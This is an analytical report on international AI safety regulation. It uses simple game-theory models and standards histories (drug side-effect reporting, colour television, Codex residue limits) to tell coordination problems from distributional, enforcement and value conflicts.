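# Coordination problems and value conflicts in international AI safety rules

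## What is the difference between a coordination problem and a value conflict?

Countries write most of their AI safety rules separately, so the rules differ. A difference is a coordination problem when every country would gain from using the same rule and they only have to agree on which one. It is a value conflict when governments want different things because they disagree about what is right or legitimate. In that case, at least one government would rather keep its own rule, even if no other country uses it, than adopt another's.

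Suppose that an AI system in a hospital recommends a dangerous dose, and the company behind it has to report the incident in both the United States and France. If the company writes the date as 05/12/2026, an American official will read it as 12 May and a French official as 5 December. The confusion could disrupt a search for similar accidents, but no government has a principle at stake in the choice of date format. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has long published a format that puts the year first, and a country that adopted it for incident reports would only have to change a habit.

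A committee on formats could not settle whether the state may score its citizens. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence passed in 2024, bans AI systems that rate people by their social behaviour when the rating leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in unrelated parts of their lives. The Chinese state has a social rating system. IANS's news agency report *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) describes a Chinese legal scholar's argument that AI could greatly improve the government's ability to monitor and assess citizens, but could also produce surveillance on a large scale. As the scholar's worry suggests, citizens may well disagree with their governments, so "China" and "Europe" here mean only the governments.

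Four kinds of requirement recur in AI safety rules. Incident reporting is a duty or practice of telling an authority when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, harm. An evaluation protocol is a set procedure for testing what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Content provenance is information attached to a text, image, sound or video that shows where it came from and whether AI made it. A prohibited use is something the law forbids people or public bodies to do with AI, such as the scoring just described.

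The European Union, the United States and China are the main sources of AI safety rules. In the United States, both the federal government and the states, notably California, write them. In China, the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, does much of this work. Standards bodies such as ISO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also write technical rules for international use, which governments may adopt or ignore.

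A coordination problem differs from a value conflict mainly in how the drawbacks of separate national rules compare with the drawbacks of a common one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both. Incompatible national standards can fragment markets and make safety measures less effective, while international coordination constrains national sovereignty and leaves countries less room to fit rules to their own cultures, economies and institutions.

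### A model with two numbers

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Two countries, A and B, each have their own rule on some matter and must choose between keeping it and adopting the other's. A country gains g, the matching gain, if both end up with the same rule. It loses d, the switching loss, if it adopts the other's rule.

If both keep their own rules, each gets 0. If B adopts A's rule, A gets g and B gets g − d. If each adopts the other's rule, each loses d and the rules still do not match. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

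Start with g = 3 and d = 0, which is the case of the date format.

| | B uses A's rule | B uses B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's rule** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a pure coordination problem because every party gains from using the same rule and none minds which rule it is. One message between the two ministries is enough to agree on one. Afterwards neither country has a reason to switch, since its payoff would drop from 3 to 0 if it went back to its old rule alone.

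Let switching cost something, so that g = 3 and d = 1.

| | B uses A's rule | B uses B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's rule** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's rule** | −1, −1 | 2, 3 |

Country A would still rather use B's rule than stand alone (2 against 0), but it would prefer that B adopted A's rule (3). This is a distributional conflict, in which every party prefers a common rule to none but each wants its own version to be the common one. Two countries whose firms have built different systems for labelling AI-made images might be in this position. Both would like a single label that every platform can read, but the one whose system is not chosen must pay to refit. Each can hold out, hoping the other will give in first, and while both do so, neither gets the benefits of a common label.

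Finally, let g = 1 and d = 3.

| | B uses A's rule | B uses B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's rule** | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's rule** | −3, −3 | −2, 1 |

A does best by keeping its own rule, whatever B does. If B also keeps its rule, A gets 0 by keeping its own and −2 by switching. If B switches to A's rule, A gets 1 by keeping its own and −3 by switching. The same holds for B, so both keep their rules. More talks would not help, because no outcome in the table is better for both than the current one. This is a value conflict, provided that the large d comes from a view about what is right.

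A country will refuse to move, whatever the other country does, exactly when d is larger than g. If the other country keeps its rule, staying gives 0 and moving gives g − d, so staying is better only when d is larger than g. If the other country moves, staying gives g and moving gives −d, so staying is always better.

A can sometimes compensate B for moving. When B moves, the two countries' results add up to 2g − d. In the last table that sum is −1, so A's gain could not cover B's loss. But if g were 2 and d were 3, B would lose 1 by moving and A would gain 2, so A could offer B something on another matter, perhaps trade, that left both ahead. B's government might still refuse to give up a principle in exchange.

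Real countries also differ in their g and d. If A has the values from the distributional case (3 and 1) and B has those from the value conflict (1 and 3), B will keep its own rule whatever A does. Knowing this, A does better to adopt B's rule and get 2 than to keep its own and get 0, so both end up with B's rule. A country with strong convictions can thus get its preferred rule adopted by a country with weak ones. The model rules out a common rule only when d exceeds g for both countries.

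### Cheating on a rule that everyone has accepted

Nothing so far involves dishonesty, since each country can see which rule the other uses. Now suppose A and B have adopted identical rules requiring each to publish the accidents its AI systems cause. Publishing accidents embarrasses a country's companies and helps foreign rivals learn from their mistakes, so a government might be tempted to officially keep the rule while concealing accidents.

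| | B discloses | B conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A conceals** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B discloses, A gets 5 by concealing and 3 by disclosing. If B conceals, A gets 1 by concealing and 0 by disclosing. So A conceals, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when each would have got 3 if both had disclosed. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two suspects under questioning, each of whom does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does. This report calls such cases enforcement problems. All gain if all keep an agreement, but each gains more by breaking it unnoticed.

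In the fourth table, as in the value conflict, each side has one course that is best whatever the other does. But the two countries in the fourth table would both be better off if something forced them to disclose. No choice of g and d produces this result in the earlier model, because if both countries abandon their favoured course there, they swap rules and each gets −d.

The incentives change if the two countries face this choice every year. Suppose each discloses until it catches the other concealing, then conceals for good. A country that cheats gains 2 a year until it is discovered (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 a year afterwards (1 instead of 3). If discovery takes one year, honesty is the better choice for any country that values next year at least half as much as this one. If discovery takes five years, the country must value next year at least about 87 per cent as much. Inspection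 matters because it can shorten the time to discovery.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI developers can write software covertly and conceal the training of models, and that outsiders cannot reliably detect what a system can do without access to it. This argument concerns development. An accident that injures members of the public is harder to hide than a training run, though a near miss inside a laboratory is probably as easy to hide as a training run. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that institutions may favour stronger safeguards and still fear losing an advantage to others that move faster.

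### Where the vocabulary comes from

The political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished the two kinds of problem in *Coordination and collaboration* (1982). He wanted to explain why self-interested states, with no government above them, ever accept joint rules. He argued that they do so because acting alone sometimes leaves them all worse off, which can happen in two ways.

In a "dilemma of common interests", such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the states want an outcome that they cannot reach or maintain by acting separately. Stein calls the remedy collaboration, meaning formal rules with ways to detect cheating and secure compliance. In a "dilemma of common aversions", all the states want to avoid an outcome, such as a collision, and there is more than one way to avoid it. The remedy is coordination, for which a self-enforcing convention is enough.

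Driving on the right is a pure convention, and driving on the left would work as well. The problem is harder when two drivers reach a crossing at the same moment, because both want to avoid a crash but neither wants to wait. Stein notes in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) that a rule could favour the powerful (Cadillacs go first, Volkswagens wait) or depend on circumstance (the car on the right goes first), and either would prevent the crash. Which sort of rule states get depends on power, as the political scientist Stephen Krasner insisted.

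Stein also observed that states break the two kinds of rule differently. A state that cheats on an arms agreement does so secretly, while a state that departs from a coordination rule does so openly, accepting some harm to itself in order to push the others towards a version it prefers. This gives a practical test. If a country announces that it will not use the common incident form, the dispute is probably over the form. If it uses the form but leaves things out, the problem is enforcement.

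Prisoner's Dilemmas and coordination games also respond differently to changing circumstances. In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), Duncan Snidal criticised the tendency to treat the Prisoner's Dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Koremenos (2009) summarises his findings in *The Continent of International Law*. Adding more states tends to make cooperation harder in a Prisoner's Dilemma but need not do so in a coordination game. The expectation of a long relationship helps deter cheating, but it can make coordination harder, because states will live with the chosen outcome for longer and so have more reason to fight over it.

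Value conflict does not fit well into Stein's scheme. Both dilemmas assume that the parties share an outcome they want or one they want to avoid, and two governments that would each rather act alone share neither. The closest match is the game that Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls Deadlock, in which at least one side prefers that nobody cooperate. Oye's example from trade is a believer in economic self-sufficiency, who would rather both countries closed their markets than both opened them. Oye advises considering Deadlock as an explanation for conflict before asking why the parties missed a mutual gain. This is good advice for AI rules, where commentators are quick to assume that governments without an agreement have failed to act on a shared interest.

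### Money, principle and a movable line

The tables show how large d is but not what causes it. A country may lose by switching because its companies have built their software around the old rule, because it would lose influence over the next version, or because it thinks the other rule is wrong. If B's loss of 3 in the third table came entirely from refitting software, the numbers would be the same and B would still refuse, but it would be a mistake to call this a value conflict. The cost of refitting shrinks when the software needs replacing anyway, and another country can pay it. A government that believes a practice is illegitimate is much less likely to accept payment, and its objection does not shrink when the software is replaced.

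There is also no sharp break between the types. Suppose g stays at 3 while d rises slowly from 0. When d is 0, the problem is pure coordination. As d rises toward 3, the problem is a distributional conflict that gets steadily worse for the country that gives way. That country still joins when d is 2.9, because it gains 0.1, but refuses when d is 3.1, even though its beliefs have hardly changed.

The line can also move while d stays the same. If trade between two countries grows, so that g rises from 1 to 4 while d remains at 3, two governments that would never have shared a rule will now do so because they would lose too much by standing alone. Their principles haven't changed, so a common rule is weak evidence of common values. Stein describes a shift in the other direction. States had long shared out radio frequencies by letting each claim whatever was free, but as the band filled up, some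 newer states came to prefer a jammed frequency to none and began to demand planned allocation.

Real agreements tend to involve several of these problems at once. Koremenos drew a random sample of 145 agreements registered with the United Nations, on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and allowed classifiers to mark more than one problem for each. They found a distribution problem in 28 per cent, an enforcement problem in 27 per cent and deadlock in 1 per cent. The deadlock figure doesn't show that deadlock is rare, because the sample contains only agreements that states signed. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting issues by such tables, arguing that states nearly always face a bargaining problem and then an enforcement problem.

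Writing on AI governance often does not distinguish between these types of problem. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that global coordination is currently unrealistic because of strategic mistrust, unequal information and divergent regulatory priorities, and recommends that willing countries adopt compatible procedures rather than uniform ones. These reasons are fair, but they need different remedies. Better inspection would ease the mistrust and the unequal information but would not change the priorities.

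*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) errs in the opposite direction. It claims that the European, American and Chinese frameworks have "genuinely incompatible internal logics" and are not different technical versions of shared values. That may be true of their treatment of surveillance, but it is hard to defend for whole frameworks, because each also contains forms, deadlines and date fields, for which d is close to zero.

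## How can a rule be sorted before anyone knows whether countries will agree on it?

Analysts often classify a dispute between two governments after talks have failed, and infer from the failure that the governments' values conflicted. That may be true, but a value conflict cannot explain the failure if the failure is the only evidence for it. The claim that value conflicts prevent agreement then becomes true by definition, so no outcome could count against it.

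The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, for example, concluded that American officials in the 1950s had Deadlock preferences about nuclear arms, because they preferred an unlimited arms race to any treaty Moscow might have signed. Fearon gave a different diagnosis of the same period. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the race was costly, but they expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first and accept worse terms later. Dulles wrote in a June 1955 memo that the Soviet economy could not "indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". On this reading, both sides could have gained from a treaty but disagreed about its terms. The lack of a treaty fits either diagnosis, but the memo, which Dulles wrote before anyone knew how the contest would end, favours Fearon's.

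Fearon thinks the weakness is general. The theory used to sort issues into games gave scholars no method for working out what states wanted, so their arguments depended mostly on that step. To avoid circular reasoning, an analyst has to establish what governments want from evidence that would exist whether or not they later agreed.

### Sorting one layer at a time

A requirement usually can't be sorted as a whole, because governments can agree on one part and disagree on another. The procedure therefore starts by splitting it into layers: its format, its threshold, who receives the information, and what follows from it. For a duty to report AI accidents, these would be the form a company fills in, how serious an accident must be before the duty applies, the authority that gets the report, and the fine or publicity that may follow.

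Nuclear testing shows why the split matters, because a single label for the whole issue would have been wrong about part of it. The United States and the Soviet Union bargained for six years over a ban on all tests, but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviets would allow on their territory or how inspectors would carry them out. In 1963 they signed a limited ban that needed no inspectors, because each side could easily tell if the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere.

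The analyst then asks three questions about each layer. One is whether governments defend their version with reasons of principle. The evidence comes from laws, court rulings and ministers' speeches. Those from before the negotiation are the most reliable, since a government that is negotiating has a motive to present an objection to expense as one of principle. Fearon notes that the American military's complaints about monitoring in SALT I, the arms talks that ended in 1972, were often a respectable cover for disliking the terms. The analyst can also check whether a government follows its principle when that is inconvenient, for instance when an ally breaks it.

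Another question is how much money or influence a country would lose by switching to a common rule. This loss need not shrink as trade grows. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2007) that globalisation increases the rewards of coordinating policy in large economies but barely changes the costs of adjusting to it.

The last question is whether a government would gain by secretly breaking a common rule, because under Stein's test an open departure counts as a dispute over terms.

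If the answers are no, almost nothing, and no, the layer is a pure coordination problem. If governments would lose something by switching but a common rule would still be worth it, the layer is a distributional conflict. If a principle makes the loss larger than the gain for at least one government, the layer is a value conflict. If only money makes the loss larger, payment can still settle the matter. A temptation to cheat adds an enforcement problem to any of these types.

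Someone who wants to find agreement can use this method to keep dividing a requirement until everybody agrees on one of the parts. Using the same four layers for every requirement, and fixing them before looking at the results, guards against this. The layers also affect one another. For example, a government may reject a harmless common form because it expects to be asked for the completed forms next.

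### Fearon's argument against sorting

Fearon's objection is more basic than the problem of evidence. He argues that bargaining and enforcement problems nearly always come together, because there are always many ways to write a treaty on arms, trade or pollution, and states will rank them differently. Even an enforcement problem therefore starts with a dispute over terms, so it makes no sense to ask whether an issue is a coordination game or a Prisoner's Dilemma.

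His model puts the two tasks in sequence. Two states can choose between two treaties, one better for each of them, and both prefer either treaty to none. Once they have chosen, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that the treaty brings a total benefit of 1 a year, of which one state gets the share s. If it cheats, it gets a larger amount, a, until the other side notices, which takes Δ years. Cooperation then collapses for good, and the state loses c a year. Future benefits shrink in value at the rate r. Keeping the treaty is worth s/r. Cheating is worth [a(1 − e^(−rΔ)) − c·e^(−rΔ)]/r, since the state enjoys a for Δ years and pays c ever after. Comparing the two, the state keeps the treaty as long as

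rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − s)].

With a = 2, c = 1 and r = 10 per cent a year, a state with an equal share (s = 0.5) will keep the treaty if the other side would detect cheating within about 6.9 years. A state that gets nothing from the treaty except an end to the costs of conflict (s = 0) will keep it only if detection takes less than about 4.1 years. Lopsided treaties are therefore harder to enforce. More patient states have a lower r, and in both cases halving r doubles the detection delay that the treaty can survive.

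Patience has the opposite effect on the bargaining. Fearon treats this phase as a war of attrition, in which each state holds out for its preferred treaty and pays the cost of having none until one of them gives in. If the two treaties give the first state x and y, and the states lose c₁ and c₂ a year without a treaty, the average wait in the slowest solution of the model is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

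In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10 per cent. The average wait is one year, and the chance of a treaty within a year is about 63 per cent. If r falls to 2 per cent, the average wait rises to five years. The long relationships Snidal describes explain part of the delay, and a patient state also loses little by conceding next year instead of this one.

Trade talks fit this pattern. In the Kennedy Round, which ended in 1967, governments made the decisive concessions just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such a deadline pass three times while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected to have to live with the result. Governments settle much faster on short-lived measures, such as joint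 intervention to steady a currency.

These are broad comparisons, and Fearon admits that discount rates are hard to measure. The result also assumes that only two treaties are possible. If negotiators can offer any compromise and know each other's costs, standard bargaining models usually predict an immediate deal, however patient the negotiators are. If they are unsure of each other's costs, long standoffs can return.

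Fearon's model also implies that treaties are a biased sample. When neither side expects an agreement to hold, neither bargains seriously, though they may talk for show or sign something vague. Studies of negotiations and signed treaties, including Koremenos's, will therefore tend to miss the worst enforcement problems. Fearon's partial remedy is to choose an issue first and follow it whether or not anyone negotiates. Examining every layer of four kinds of requirement does much the same.

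The objection defeats any scheme that gives each issue a single label, but it is much weaker against one that lets a layer carry several. Fearon allows that bargaining and enforcement may arise differently in different areas "at a lower level of generality", and layers are at that level. His formula can also rank layers. If the two treaties differ by 0.1 instead of 1, with the other numbers from his example unchanged, the average wait drops from a year to about a month. As the difference approaches zero, the problem becomes pure coordination. The model leaves out value conflict, the opposite extreme, because it assumes that both states prefer either treaty to none. The questions about principle and cost are meant to find out whether they do.

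### Two sorting schemes made for AI

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) sorted AI rules another way in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* They rated nine policy areas by four factors that give states a reason to regulate together: harm that crosses borders, regulatory arbitrage (firms moving to wherever the rules are weakest), uneven capacity to govern, and the need for systems and rules to work together. They found strong benefits from international rules for overseeing computing providers, content provenance, model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias reduction. The Centre for Future Generations' summary of the same title suggests leaving these four areas to national governments or to lighter international arrangements.

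Only the need to work together is much like g, the matching gain. Cross-border harm depends on how good the other country's rule is, not on whether the two rules match. Two countries with identical but weak rules on testing AI models get the full matching gain and still expose each other to dangerous models. Arbitrage gives each government a reason to make its rule a little laxer than its neighbour's, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Capacity matters because a government may sincerely adopt a rule but lack the staff to apply it, which can look like cheating from abroad.

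None of the four factors measures d, the switching loss. They show why countries would want a common rule but not why they might refuse one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same four factors but also lists drawbacks of a common rule, including less room for governments to experiment with regulation and long negotiations between countries whose values differ.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked what a state risks by working with a rival. Joint work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the state itself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. They judged verification methods and written protocols easier to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Evaluations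 carry risk partly because testers develop techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and a rival could use these techniques to improve its own models.

The switching loss leaves these risks out too, because they come from sitting down with the other country to write a rule and not from adopting its rule. Two rivals could copy the same published test without ever meeting and run almost none of these risks. The two studies together cover three of the four kinds of requirement:

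| Requirement | Benefit of international rules, in Dennis and colleagues | Cooperation with a rival, in Bucknall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | strong | easier (as a protocol) |
| Evaluation protocols | strong | harder (as evaluation) |
| Content provenance | strong | easier (as verification) |
| Prohibited uses | not rated | not rated |

The two studies disagree about evaluation, but they can both be right, since an activity may be very useful and also dangerous to share. However, each study sorts whole areas. A rule on evaluation includes the questions in a test, the score that counts as dangerous, and the consequence of reaching that score, and there is no reason to expect the same rating for all of these. Neither study rates bans, where value conflicts seem most likely.

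### The same rule for different reasons

The question about principle needs care, because governments with opposed principles may still want the same rule. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1994) called such cases "incompletely theorized agreements". People may want the law to protect an endangered species because they think humans owe something to nature, because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, or because it might one day yield a medicine. They can pass the law without agreeing on which reason is best. Two people can likewise accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without sharing a theory of punishment.

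Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people agree on an abstract principle but not on what it requires, as when they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. He thought agreement on particulars was especially valuable for judges, who must decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues with different philosophies. He contrasted such agreement with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people mainly share abstract principles while disagreeing about particular cases.

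Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought the idea to AI policy. They addressed a split between researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more powerful future systems. Both camps could support the same limits on AI-driven disinformation, or the same norms on publishing research that others might misuse. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of such agreement between states, and mention an earlier proposal to base AI cooperation across cultures on overlapping consensus.

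They also note that such an agreement can break without warning, because nobody has worked out which future cases it covers. It may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst of both worlds, they say, is an agreement on something like "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement and still gives nobody an instruction to follow.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that the two countries agree most strongly that developers should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. This is the most hopeful current example of agreement, and Washington and Beijing could use the same test even if they supported it for entirely different reasons. But if they agree only that testing is good, they still have to do the harder work of agreeing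 on a test, just as people who agree that murder is wrong can disagree about whether abortion is murder.

So a layer is not a value conflict merely because each government gives a principled reason for its own version, unless the other's version also violates that principle. If one government requires a label on AI-made video to protect voters and another requires the same label to protect public order, d may be close to zero. If one of them also wants the label to identify whoever made the video, and the other sees that as an attack on anonymous speech, they have a value conflict, but only over what the label contains.

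### What each label predicts

Convergence needs a three-step measure that does not depend on the labels. Two countries have a shared vocabulary when their official documents define a layer's main terms in the same way or point to the same definition. They have shared rule text when their laws or official standards require the same thing, so that a company that complies in one country would also comply in the other. They have shared practice when companies and authorities actually do the same thing, for example when an office in one country can use a report written for the other without reworking it.

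Shared text and shared practice need separate records. Drezner uses the term "sham standards" for international rules so loose that they have no real effect, as Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) explains. Such rules would count as shared text but fail on practice. Shared practice can also come before shared text, since companies that sell everywhere may use one form long before any law requires it.

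| Label | What should happen | What would count against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | Technical staff settle on one version quickly, and practice follows without inspection | Officials try to agree and spend years failing |
| Distributional conflict | Rival versions last for some time, with offers and counteroffers. Then one version wins, or a way of translating between them does | Everyone adopts one version at once, or nobody ever proposes terms |
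| Enforcement problem | Text stays vague, or practice falls short of it, until outsiders can check | Countries comply fully in places where nobody could catch them cheating |
| Value conflict | Countries may share vocabulary but not precise text on the disputed layer, and payment does not change this | A government adopts the version it condemned, and applies it, though its gain from matching has not grown |

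When a layer has two labels, both predictions apply. If governments disagree over the terms and would also be tempted to cheat, we should expect them to agree on a common text late and put it into practice even later. In Fearon's model, the wait should be longer for rules that governments expect to last for decades. It should be shorter when the others can go ahead without the holdout, as when France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area while negotiations with Britain dragged on in the 1980s.

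In a pure coordination problem, countries will keep different rules, even though no one objects to a common one, if matching brings too little benefit for anyone to organize a meeting. The prediction that they will agree therefore holds only where the gain from matching is large enough to be worth some officials' time. An analyst has to state this condition beforehand, or lack of interest could be used to excuse every failed prediction.

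After three years of talks, distributional and value conflicts are hard to tell apart because both look like disagreement. How governments behave is a better guide than whether they have agreed. Governments that are bargaining tend to make offers, set deadlines and hint at what they would accept in return, while those defending a principle have little reason to do any of this on the disputed point. However, to get a better deal, a government can pretend that it won't compromise, and in Fearon's model it has a motive to do so.

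By late 2026 many AI rules are already in force, so nobody can sort them without knowing something about the outcome. The best available protection against hindsight is to label each rule using evidence from when governments first wrote their rules, and to judge convergence by what governments and their companies did afterwards.

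## What happened when standards bodies faced both kinds of question?

Standards bodies have been writing international rules for more than a century, and in some cases records show both the governments' motives and the outcome. The four histories here come from medicine, television, food and finance. They are not a random sample, and a few well-chosen cases can support almost any theory, so the details that fit the predictions poorly deserve as much attention as those that fit well.

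### Reports of drug side effects

When a patient reacts badly to a medicine, the company that sells it may have to tell regulators in several countries. A company whose AI system caused harm in several countries would be in the same position, so drug safety is the closest precedent for a common AI incident form. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and companies agree on technical requirements, wrote both a format and a vocabulary for these reports. The format, E2B, sets out the data fields of an electronic report. According to ICH training material (ICH, 2025), a valid report needs at least one reporter, one reaction and one suspect medicine. The vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), arranges medical terms in five levels, from very specific terms up to 27 broad classes, so that officials in Tokyo and Washington can file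 the same reaction under the same name.

No government had a principle at stake in how data fields were numbered, and agreement on the text came fairly easily. ICH says it endorsed the format on 17 July 1997, and the FDA, the American drug regulator, issued it in January 1998. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle recount in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (2025) that the MedDRA dictionary followed in March 1999 and that the European, Japanese and American regulators all adopted it. They work for the organisation that maintains the dictionary, so their praise of it calls for some caution, but others confirm how widely it spread. Sharma's *Introduction to MedDRA* (2021) counts 6,800 subscribing organisations in 127 countries by December 2020.

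Two features kept the switching loss small. The compilers drew on existing vocabularies, including one from the World Health Organization (WHO) and an American one called COSTART, so no group lost all its old terms. Regulators pay nothing for the dictionary, while companies pay according to their turnover. Users still had to spend time learning it, as the 1999 review *The medical dictionary for regulatory activities (MedDRA)* warned. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the WHO's own monitoring centre later helped countries move from the WHO vocabulary to MedDRA. This suggests that the centre wasn't defending its vocabulary as a matter of principle.

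Putting the standard into practice took much longer. Electronic reporting became compulsory in Europe in November 2005, according to *Implementing ISO ICSR/ICH E2B(R3)*, a set of slides from the European Medicines Agency. The FDA issued its rule requiring electronic reports in June 2014. The regions had also added their own requirements. SGS, which sells services to drug makers, complained that the goal of sending one report to all three regions had not been met, despite the effort since 1997. ICH released a revised version for consultation in May 2005 and published it in 2013. The FDA began accepting that version in January 2024 and, after a six-month extension, made it compulsory from 1 October 2026 for reports sent through its electronic gateway, 29 years after ICH endorsed the first version. FDA's *Electronic Submission of Postmarketing Individual Case Safety Reports* (2026) still includes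 a separate American guide to regional fields.

The prediction for pure coordination problems was correct about agreement on the text but too optimistic about adoption. Nobody seems to have resisted the new version on principle. But ICH also supplied a tool for converting reports between the old and new versions, and a regulator whose old system works gains little by replacing it. Companies bear the cost of changing software and have no reason to hurry until a regulator sets a date.

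Delay also makes harmonisation harder. In *All or Nothing*, Urpelainen (2009) argues that national rules become harder to change as firms and officials build routines around them, so states should coordinate early. Urpelainen tested this on efforts to harmonise chemical regulation in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, using official records and dozens of interviews. Members agreed to accept one another's test data but failed to agree on how companies should notify authorities of new chemicals. Urpelainen attributes the difference to how incompatible the national systems had already become. Both issues looked equally technical, so we cannot judge how hard an AI rule will be to harmonise by how technical it looks.

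### Colour television

A common colour television system would have let broadcasters exchange programmes without extra equipment and manufacturers sell one set across Europe. The International Radio Consultative Committee (CCIR), part of the ITU, discussed the matter from 1955 to 1966 but did not agree on a common system.

The United States adopted NTSC as its color television standard in 1953. The French inventor Henri de France patented SECAM in 1956, and Walter Bruch of the West German firm Telefunken presented PAL in 1962. Time's *Europe*, a magazine report from the 1960s, repeated a claim by NTSC's competitors that only 5 per cent of the parts differed. *International standards for color television* (Herbstreit and Pouliquen, 1967), written from inside the CCIR, said the committee had recommended no single system chiefly because none was overwhelmingly superior. That explanation seems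 odd, because choosing among options that are about equally good should be easier, unless the parties care who owns the one chosen.

*The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets' market in France (1948-1985)* quotes archives showing that French officials cared a great deal about which television standard their country used. In February 1965 Philippe Olivier, an adviser to the French information minister, noted that West German sets cost 25 to 30 per cent less to make than French ones. He warned that if both countries adopted the same system, French industry would face German competition without protection. In the 1950s the head of French broadcasting had already described the country's unusual black-and-white standard, with 819 lines to the picture, as a "technical bolt" that would work better than a customs duty.

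Countries bargained over which colour television system to adopt. Two days before the CCIR met in Vienna in 1965, France and the Soviet Union announced that they would cooperate on a system based on SECAM. The Germans and Americans answered with a joint proposal. At the meeting, 22 delegations preferred SECAM, 12 PAL and 6 NTSC, and 3 gave no opinion. Before the next meeting, in Oslo in the summer of 1966, Hood (1966), in *The Colour War*, called agreement a "fragile hope". In Oslo, France and the Soviet Union offered a compromise, SECAM IV, which was technically closer to PAL and NTSC. West Germany and Britain replied that it was still at the laboratory stage and that they wanted to start colour broadcasts in autumn 1967. Even France hardly promoted it. Fifteen delegations backed the existing SECAM, 12 PAL and 3 the compromise, while 6 abstained or had no preference. ITU's *Documents of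 the XIth Plenary Assembly* (1967) describe the colour systems in reports but contain no recommendation choosing one.

Urpelainen's work helps explain why compromise failed. Standards often have what he calls increasing returns, meaning that each extra share of the prize is worth more than the last. In his illustration, the whole prize is worth 1 to a state, but half of it is worth only a quarter. Both states would then rather toss a coin for the whole prize, which is worth a half to each on average, than share it. A system that was half French and half German would have forced factories in both countries to refit. But a coin toss settles the matter only if the loser accepts the result. The CCIR could only advise, so West Germany could ignore the count in Oslo even if France won it.

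A distributional conflict should produce offers, counteroffers and surviving rival versions, as happened here. It should also end in a way of translating between the versions, and by 1975 the French subsidiary of the Dutch firm Philips could make sets that received both PAL and SECAM. But the term "distributional conflict" fits France badly. French manufacturers were better off with a separate system than with a common PAL because the difference kept competitors out. The two-number model cannot represent a country that profits from not matching, because its matching gain is always positive. France's switching loss exceeded its gain because of money and some prestige (the information minister, Alain Peyrefitte, likened SECAM to the French nuclear force), and there was no disagreement about right and wrong.

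Under the predictions, payment can settle a case like that, but here it rewarded the split. PAL incorporated SECAM patents, so German manufacturers paid licence fees to the French. The historian Patrick Fridenson estimated the French return on SECAM patents at 500 million francs, for 100 million spent on research. French firms kept the fees as well as their home market, where imports made up only 6 per cent of the colour sets bought in 1970.

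### Drugs in meat

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two United Nations agencies founded in 1963, writes food standards and normally does so by consensus. Its session in Rome in July 2012 dealt with both kinds of question in the same week. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the Commission adopted over 270 limits on pesticide residues and more than 150 provisions on food additives, and the report mentions no vote on any of them. The Commission also gave up on a standard for processed cheese. Several members argued that the product was impossible to standardise and that nobody had identified any harm to trade, so the gain from a shared standard was too small to be worth the officials' time.

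Farmers mix the drug ractopamine into feed to make pigs and cattle leaner, and a little of it stays in the meat. The United States wanted Codex to set a maximum residue level, because a limit would imply that meat below it was safe to import. Codex's scientific advisers had reviewed the drug in 2004 and 2006. *What's the Beef with Food standards?* (Smythe, 2013) recounts that the European Food Safety Authority objected in 2009 that the human data were limited, and that China said the testing had neglected organs its consumers often eat. The proposal had been stuck at the last of eight procedural steps since 2010.

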